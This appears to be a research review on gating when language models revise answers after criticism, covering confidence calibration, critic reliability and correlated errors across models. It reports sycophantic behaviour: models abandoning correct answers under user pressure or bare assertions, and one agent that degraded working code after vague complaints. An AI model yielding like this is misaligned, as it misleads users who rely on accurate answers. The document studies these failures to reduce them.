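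The result reverses when the critic usually has useful information, as in the financial questions where claim lists did harm. Flash-Lite passed 66% of these tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 78% when they wrote the record after reading the critic's message, compared with 20% and 42% when they wrote it before. A record written beforehand protects the model's initial beliefs from revision, including the mistaken ones.

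Early records also cause trouble while work is unfinished. To limit this, a version called On-Demand Betting has the agent state one overall confidence before it sees the user's message. If that confidence is 0.9 or higher, the agent skips the record and responds to the message directly. Otherwise it writes the full list. Across four smaller models, On-Demand Betting used 85% fewer tokens on records than writing one every turn.

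In coding sessions that mixed mistaken complaints with valid bug reports, 3.8 Flash fixed 17 of 23 real bugs with the selective record and 12 without a record. But the four models together completed 35 of 80 tasks with no record, 29 with the selective record and 22 with a record every turn. The selective record also removes protection from the work the agent is most confident in, which a gate should protect most.

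A record written before the next message can still reflect earlier criticism. In one session, an agent had met all six of a task's goals when the user made a vague complaint. The agent correctly kept its work, but in its next record it listed the code as needing revision and cited the complaint as evidence. After a second complaint, it rewrote the code, and the new version met only one of the six goals.

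Bui works at Google and tested only Google's Gemini models, using simulated users whose mistaken complaints were usually short. Real users often mix valid and mistaken points in one message. The timing result is consistent with how confidence signals behaved in other models, but the size of the benefit may differ for other models and real users.

### What a trained gate should read

A trained gate should measure confidence mainly from a prompt that contains the question, the draft and the checks behind it, but no criticism from any earlier turn. The critic's record and the content of the critique should be separate inputs. For longer work, the gate needs a separate confidence reading for each claim. Bui found that models judged the single requirement under challenge much more accurately than a whole patch, which fails if it misses one case.

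If nobody recorded the model's confidence before it read the criticism, software can still measure it afterward by querying a copy that hasn't seen the criticism. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a version of this on disputes in which one side was the user. A copy of the model judged each dispute without knowing which side was the user, and the original model then saw the copy's verdict. The two models tested followed their blinded copies in 85% and 79% of cases. They still favoured the user somewhat, so a gate should apply the blinded reading directly instead of passing it to the model as advice. The models also rarely consulted a copy unprompted, and when they did, they often gave it too little information.

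Measuring confidence before the model reads the criticism doesn't make the gate accurate. In *Room to Reconsider*, Qwen3-4B's confidence before the challenge predicted which correct answers it would abandon with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80, depending on how long its replies could be. Even with long replies, the model abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers it had given with at least 90% confidence. The study also steered the models' activations towards keeping an answer whenever a gate predicted that the draft was right. This gate had an AUROC of 0.81 and improved accuracy by at most 0.4 points in Qwen3-4B and 1.0 in Qwen3-8B. A gate that always predicted correctly improved accuracy by 6.9 and 1.5 points, respectively.

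Measuring again makes sense when the prompt contains new information that bears on the answer, such as a failing test, a document or a changed requirement. The only information in a bare objection is the critic's record, which the odds formula already counts. An alternative answer can be new information too. In Tran's experiment, 81 answers were still wrong after one request to answer again. Further requests, up to the fifth turn, corrected two of them and a fresh conversation corrected none, while stating the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

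New content isn't always true or relevant, though. In the same experiment, stating a wrong answer without any argument overturned 77 of the 119 correct answers. Retrieved sentences that contained the answer repaired 67% to 76% of persistent errors across four models. Sentences without the answer repaired at most 12%, and they cut accuracy on previously correct answers from 100% to between 30% and 78%. Confidence measured again right after such a message may only reflect what the message said.

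The better order is to check the content of the criticism first and measure confidence afterwards. If the critic supplies a failing input, the agent runs it and replaces the old evidence with the result. If the critic supplies a document or an argument, the gate can measure confidence using a prompt that includes that material but leaves out the accusation and the user's preference. Atwell and colleagues used a similar comparison when they attributed the same opinion to a third party instead of the user. No one seems to have tested this kind of partial blinding in a gate.

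The model's own further work can also count as new evidence. In *Room to Reconsider*, a user questioned Qwen3-4B's answers to multiple-choice questions without giving a reason. When replies were limited to 96 tokens, the model corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, which raises the break-even point from 59% to 76%. The objection was the same, but the longer reply let the model work through the question again.

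If the gate measures confidence again after the model reads the critique, it shouldn't also divide the odds by the critic's ratio, because that would count the critique twice. It can compare the new confidence directly with the break-even point. This requires calibrating post-critique confidence separately, as MTCal does for each turn.

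## Does confidence in an answer predict when the criticism is right?

Confidence measured before the criticism arrives estimates whether the draft is right. A gate that decides when to revise also has to estimate whether the criticism is right and whether revising will help, and confidence in the draft predicts one of these much better than the other.

When a critic says only that the draft is wrong, the criticism is right exactly when the draft is wrong. A model that gives its draft a 70% chance of being right therefore gives the objection a 30% chance, before any adjustment for the critic's record. If the critic objects to every draft, the model's confidence predicts which objections are right exactly as well as it predicts which drafts are right. A confidence signal that ranks drafts with an AUROC of 0.8, for example, ranks the objections with the same AUROC when its order is reversed.

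A critic who proposes another answer claims more than one who only rejects the draft. On a question with four options, a wrong draft leaves three candidates, one of them right, so the critic can be right to reject the draft but wrong about the replacement. Confidence in the draft doesn't help the model choose among the three. A critic who gives reasons can also be partly right, as when a code reviewer correctly suspects a function but blames the wrong line.

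Whether revising will help depends on how often the model repairs wrong answers and breaks right ones, as well as on its confidence. Suppose two drafts each have a 40% chance of being right after an objection. One is a sum, and by redoing sums the model repairs 60% of its errors and breaks 5% of its right answers. The other is the birth year of an obscure poet, where a second guess repairs 2% of errors and breaks 10% of right answers. By the repair-and-break condition, revising helps if the draft's chance of being right is below 92% for the sum or below 17% for the birth year. The model should therefore redo the sum and keep the birth year, although it is equally confident in both drafts.

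### Do models follow right criticism more than wrong criticism?

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, compared how ten models respond to right and wrong suggestions on SycoBench-600, a set of 600 four-option questions. When the draft was right, a simulated user proposed a wrong option. When it was wrong, the user proposed the right one. Here are seven of the ten:

| Model | Right drafts abandoned after a wrong suggestion | Wrong drafts corrected after a right suggestion |
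|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.7% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.9% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.9% | 70.5% |
| Gemma3-4B | 49.9% | 35.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% |

Most of these models, all small or more than a year old, followed right suggestions far more often than wrong ones. This could be because models tend to be more confident in their drafts when they are right, or because they can recognize a right answer they failed to produce. The study didn't measure confidence, so its results can't separate these explanations. SmolLM3-3B corrected every error by adopting whatever the user proposed, so one column alone is misleading.

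Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, found that six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters were much worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. They asked each question twice and inserted six lines reading "The answer is X" in between, with no hint of who was speaking. When X was the wrong option that the model rated most likely, the models abandoned 66.5% of their right answers. When X was right, they corrected 63.1% of their wrong ones. When simply asked to double-check, they abandoned 10.3% of their right answers and corrected 7.6% of their wrong ones.

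Confidence protected right answers only a little in that experiment. Among right answers given with less than 90% confidence, the wrong text overturned 77.3%, about eleven points more than among all right answers. After flipping, the models were usually confident in the new wrong answer, and simple recalibration did not restore the original one.

### Predicting the effect of a revision

*Return or Revise?* (September 2026) is the most direct test of whether a gate should predict the draft's correctness or the revision's effect. Llama 3.1 8B first answers a short factual question from memory. The same model then sees the question, its draft and five passages retrieved from Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the draft unless the passages clearly support a different answer. The retrieved text is the only challenge to the draft, so the experiment has no critic whose hit rate and false-alarm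 rate could be measured.

The researchers ran this with three kinds of search. DPR matches questions to passages by learned representations of their meaning, BM25 matches words, and the third method uses a model called MonoT5 to reorder the BM25 results. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model graded each draft and revision against a list of accepted answers to determine whether revising fixed the draft, broke it or left its grade unchanged. The researchers used 134,847 questions for training and 25,870 for testing. More than half of the test questions came from PopQA, a collection not used in training.

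With DPR, revision fixed 9.3% of all drafts and broke 3.1%. It repaired about 18% of the wrong drafts and broke about 6% of the right ones. At those rates, revising every draft raises accuracy as long as fewer than 73% of the drafts are right. Only 47.4% were, so a gate could improve on revising everything only by blocking revisions that would break right drafts.

The researchers fine-tuned two gates from the same Llama model, with the same data and training budget. Both read the question, the draft and the passages before any revision existed. One learned to predict whether the draft was right, and the other learned to predict whether revising would fix it, break it or do neither. The table gives final accuracy, averaged over three training runs per gate.

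| Search method | Keep every draft | Revise every draft | Gate predicting draft correctness | Gate predicting the revision's effect | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 47.4% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.9% | 56.7% |
| BM25 | 47.4% | 54.6% | 55.7% | 56.0% | 58.0% |
| BM25 and MonoT5 | 47.4% | 57.8% | 58.5% | 58.8% | 60.8% |

Predicting whether the draft was correct gained 0.58 to 1.11 points over always revising, and predicting the effect of revision added another 0.23 to 0.68. This extra gain was statistically reliable across training runs only for DPR. When both gates revised the same share of drafts, the effect gate was ahead at nearly every share in all nine comparisons. Predicting correctness accounted for 46% to 83% of the total gain.

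That result gives only limited support to gates that rely on confidence, because the gate predicting draft correctness also used the retrieved passages. If three passages give the same answer as the draft, the draft is probably right, but that evidence comes from outside the model. P(True), which Llama produced without the passages, is closer to the model's own confidence. A gate based on that score sent 85% to 93% of drafts for revision and scored 0.03 to 0.09 points higher than revising every draft.

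A further experiment confirms that most of the useful signal was in the passages. The researchers retrained the effect gate with every word of the passages blanked out, or with passages fetched for some other question. Its gain over always revising fell from 1.10–1.33 points to 0.18–0.25. When they removed the draft instead, the gain was 0.56–0.69 points. If criticism works the same way, a gate that reads the criticism should beat one that reads only the draft, at least when the criticism is substantive.

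The effect gate still let through 38% to 46% of the revisions that made a correct draft wrong, along with 94% to 96% of those that corrected a wrong one. Many of the harmful revisions came from passages on a related but different subject. The model correctly answered that the Golden State Warriors won their first NBA championship in 1947, then read about the teams of 2015 to 2018 and changed its answer to 2015. Asked who wrote the screenplay of *The Terminal*, it replaced the right name with one from passages about *The Terminator*. With DPR, revision made 16.5% of correct drafts wrong when none of the five passages contained an accepted answer, and 2.7% when at least three did.

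Replacing the revision with a different alternative to the draft helped more than improving the gate. Llama also wrote a fresh answer from the passages without seeing its draft. With DPR, this answer was right only 49.1% of the time, less often than the revision, but it failed on different questions. A gate choosing between the draft and the fresh answer reached 57.1% accuracy, against 55.0% for the same gate choosing between the draft and the revision. The gains were also about two points with the other search methods, and 4.0 to 4.6 points with a different model, OLMo 3 7B. Adding the revision as a third option gave no reliable further gain.

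A gate also has little damage to prevent when the reviser rarely breaks drafts. GPT-OSS-20B broke only 1.2% to 1.6% of drafts, and the gate gained at most 0.19 points over revising everything.

### Gates that see only the first answer

In Zhang's study of 29 models, each model rechecked its own answer without outside criticism, so a gate had to work from the first response alone. The gates were small classifiers trained to predict helpful and harmful flips. Their inputs were summaries of the token probabilities, the model's probability for each possible answer, the length of the response and whether it contained a properly formatted final answer.

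Three cases show how differently this can turn out. Corr2Cause, in the last row, asks whether a causal claim follows from some stated correlations.

| Model and test | Keep every draft | Revise every draft | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B lost more than eight points when it revised every answer. With the gate it gained five, because the gate allowed 276 helpful answer changes and 106 harmful ones. On GSM8K, almost all the improvement came from revising, and the gate added 0.6 points. On Corr2Cause, the gate prevented a gain of nearly 28 points.

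Three other models started at exactly 84.77% on Corr2Cause, which is probably the score for giving the same answer every time. The failure on this test may therefore have happened because the recheck pushed Qwen3-Coder towards the more common answer. A gate that looks at one response at a time could not detect that the model's answers lean the wrong way overall, but a few dozen labelled examples would be enough to show it.

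Across the 78 combinations of model and test with a gate result, the gate beat both fixed policies in 19 of 25 on BoolQ, 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. Gates that used only confidence and token probabilities beat both in 10 of 17, 4 of 14 and 1 of 15. Gates that used only the format of the answer did so in 15 of 23, 2 of 18 and 5 of 19. The three groups of results cover different models and use different classifiers, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that confidence is the main reason gates work when they do.

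Zhang describes the gate results as exploratory. The surviving records don't link every result to a saved gate, and they don't prove that each gate was tested on questions it had never seen. The study also used a rule to pick one of the three policies for each combination of model and test. In 10 of the 82 combinations, the chosen policy did worse than leaving the drafts alone.

### When the critic is always right

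*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on nine question sets. The models received feedback only on wrong answers, so it was always right to call an answer wrong. In the main version, GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer, along with a worked solution where one existed, and explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The tested model then tried again, up to ten times.

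The models still failed to fix many errors. On AIME, even the best of them scored 15 to 25 points lower than it would have if it had used all the sound feedback. The researchers had another model classify the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved. It attributed 63% to 100% of these failures, depending on the question set, to Claude not using clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback.

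When Jiang and colleagues tested Llama 4 Scout on four question sets, token-probability confidence in the first answer strongly predicted whether that answer was right on all four, but it predicted improvement poorly. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, answers with middling confidence improved most. On MMLU and a harder version of it, gains were fairly flat, though slightly larger at low confidence. On TriviaQA, gains varied with no pattern. On five-digit multiplication, confidence did not correlate significantly with final accuracy for either Scout or Maverick.

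This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers measured the gain in accuracy within each confidence group, and a group that starts out mostly right has few errors to fix. A group that goes from 50% to 60% has fixed a fifth of its errors, while one that goes from 90% to 95% has fixed half. Similar gains across groups could therefore hide a repair rate that rises with confidence. The conclusion for a gate is much the same either way, because a draft that is probably wrong is not necessarily one the model can fix.

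The content of the feedback mattered a great deal. Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME when the feedback explained the mistake, 26.7 points more than when it said only that the answer was wrong. (The test has 30 problems, so the difference is eight problems.)

A revision can follow a good critique and still be no better. In *Seq@K* (2026), which gives agents feedback over several attempts, many revisions that address every point still fail because they break a requirement the previous version met. A better critic doesn't always produce a better revision either. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), replacing a small critic with a larger one sometimes made the same author model follow the feedback less faithfully. The study concludes that the quality of a critique, judged on its own, doesn't predict how useful it will be to a given author model.

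When the criticism is a bare objection, how distinct the helpful and harmful flips are depends on the length of the reply. *Room to Reconsider* trained a linear probe on the models' internal activations to predict which wrong answers a model would correct, then tested whether it also predicted which right answers the model would abandon. When the reply limit was short enough to cut off the models' reasoning, the probe predicted these harmful flips with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model and layer, and improved on confidence alone. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it added nothing beyond confidence.

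This is probably because a model that can't reason before answering has a general tendency to change its answer, which leads it both to abandon right answers and to correct wrong ones. Steering Qwen3-4B towards keeping its answer, with no reasoning allowed, cut the rate of abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the rate of corrected wrong answers from 13.8% to 1.5%. Training models to resist pressure involves a similar trade-off. With full replies the two behaviours are less closely linked, so a gate has a better chance of stopping the model from abandoning right answers without also stopping it from correcting wrong ones.

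### Errors the model is sure of

A gate that stops a model from revising its confident answers also stops it from correcting its confident mistakes, where critics are most valuable. The share of errors left uncorrected this way depends mainly on how accurate the model already is.

Suppose confidence is calibrated and the drafts are spread evenly between some lowest confidence and 100%. Errors then thin out steadily as confidence rises and vanish at 100%. Write A for the model's accuracy and t for the confidence above which the gate keeps a draft. The share of all errors that the gate shields is

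$$\left(\frac{1-t}{2(1-A)}\right)^2$$

as long as some drafts fall below t. Otherwise the gate shields every error. The table uses the two thresholds worked out earlier for a repair rate of 40% and a break rate of 10%: 80% when a critic's objections carry no information, and 94% when each objection divides the odds that a draft is right by four. For comparison, the table includes a model whose accuracy at every level is ten points below its confidence.

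| Accuracy of drafts | Errors shielded at 80%, calibrated | At 80%, overconfident | At 94%, calibrated | At 94%, overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 10% | 0.4% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 33% | 1% | 6.5% |
| 80% | 25% | 100% | 2% | 20% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 9% | 100% |

So the worry is minor for a weak model and serious for a strong one, especially a strong model with inflated confidence.

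The number of shielded errors overstates how much accuracy the gate loses, however. The 80% threshold shields every error of the calibrated model that is right 90% of the time, but reopening 1,000 of its drafts would fix 40 and break 90, so they are better left alone. The gate does fail for the overconfident model with 80% accuracy, because half of its drafts have a true chance of being correct below 80% and should go back for revision. But the loss is small. Those 500 drafts average 75% accuracy, so reopening them would fix 50 and break about 38, a net gain of 12 per 1,000 drafts.

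The loss is much larger when the critic has good evidence. If a critic objects to 80% of wrong drafts and 1% of right ones, perhaps because every objection comes with a failing test, an objection divides the odds that a draft is right by 80. The threshold then rises to 99.7%, and for a calibrated model with 90% accuracy the gate protects only about 0.02% of errors from revision. A gate with a fixed cutoff would still ignore this critic when the model's confidence is above the cutoff. A gate that adjusts its threshold would also ignore the critic if the model reports 100% confidence in its mistakes, because no finite amount of evidence can lower a probability of 100%.

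Reported confidence does run that high, as it did in Xie and colleagues' test of Qwen3-4B. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), which tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, found that models were usually less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, but that confidence often stayed high in both. For one setting of a DeepSeek model, average confidence was nearly identical in right and wrong answers. Whether a model spontaneously hedges is also a poor guide to whether its answer is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no expression of doubt, so a gate that reopened only hedged answers would miss about three-quarters of the errors. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, which gives an AUROC of 0.56.

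The practical solution is to let checkable evidence, such as an input that crashes the program, bypass the gate however sure the model is. Calibration training helps with some of the remaining errors by lowering the model's confidence in wrong answers below the threshold, as it did in Guo, Gu and colleagues' experiments. Confident errors will still get through when the critic objects without giving evidence, because the gate has no better information than the model's confidence.

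### Critics with the same blind spots

Developers often use a language model to criticise drafts from another model or from a copy of itself. If both make mistakes on the same questions, the critic will approve the drafts that need correcting.

Nee and colleagues measured how far models share their errors, using first answers to 555 of the SycoBench questions from seven models, among them GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral 7B. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.285, where 0 means independent and 1 means they fail on the same questions. They convert this into an effective number of independent models:

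$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Seven models with a correlation of ρ = 0.285 are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. For the three small models that the researchers ran themselves, the correlation was 0.340 and the effective number 1.8. These figures come from models answering separately, with no author or critic, so applying them to criticism takes an extra assumption.

Suppose the critic answers the question itself and objects whenever its answer differs from the draft, and that author and critic each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors are independent, the critic objects to 93% of wrong drafts and 20% of right ones. If their errors have a correlation of 0.285, and they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the critic objects to 74% of wrong drafts and 14% of right ones. The 60% figure is what Kim, Garg and colleagues found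 on one leaderboard in a 2025 analysis of over 350 models, cited in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026).

Each objection is slightly stronger evidence than before, dividing the odds that the draft is right by 5.2 instead of 4.7. But the critic now misses 26% of wrong drafts, up from 7%, and those drafts never reach a gate that is applied only after an objection. Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that larger and more accurate models have more highly correlated errors, so replacing both models with better ones may not fix the problem.

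Correlation also weakens a second opinion. In the earlier example, two objections lowered confidence in a draft from 90% to 36% if the critics were independent, but only to 69% if one was a copy of the other. If the critics' verdicts have a correlation of 0.285 among right drafts and also among wrong ones, two objections divide the odds by 8 instead of 16, and confidence falls to 53%. In practice, two reviews by the same model overlap only partly. *When Does a Second Model Help?* compared reviews of the same work by one model and found that 52.2% of the problems raised in either review appeared in both.

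Jiang and colleagues conclude that models tend to fail on different questions, because the errors of Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick overlapped little. That seems right for multiplication, but their MMLU results are a very strong sign of shared failures. All three models failed on 1 of 141 multiplication problems, and on 11 of the 55 MMLU questions that any of them missed. The models averaged 30 failures each out of roughly 1,400 MMLU questions, so if the failures were independent, the expected number of questions that all three missed would be about 0.01.

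Nee and colleagues' results also suggest that, with several critics, weighing each critic's record works better than counting objections. At least one of their seven models gave the right answer on 99.8% of questions, so the errors differ enough for criticism to help. Yet the most popular answer was right only 88.6% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the best single model. Weighting each model's vote by its record in the subject, estimated from other questions, raised accuracy to 96.2%. With the three small models, voting scored 73.7%, the best model 78.8% and the weighted vote 79.7%, while at least one model was right on 90.3% of questions. In both groups, the weighted vote still missed most of the improvement possible from following a model that was right on each question.
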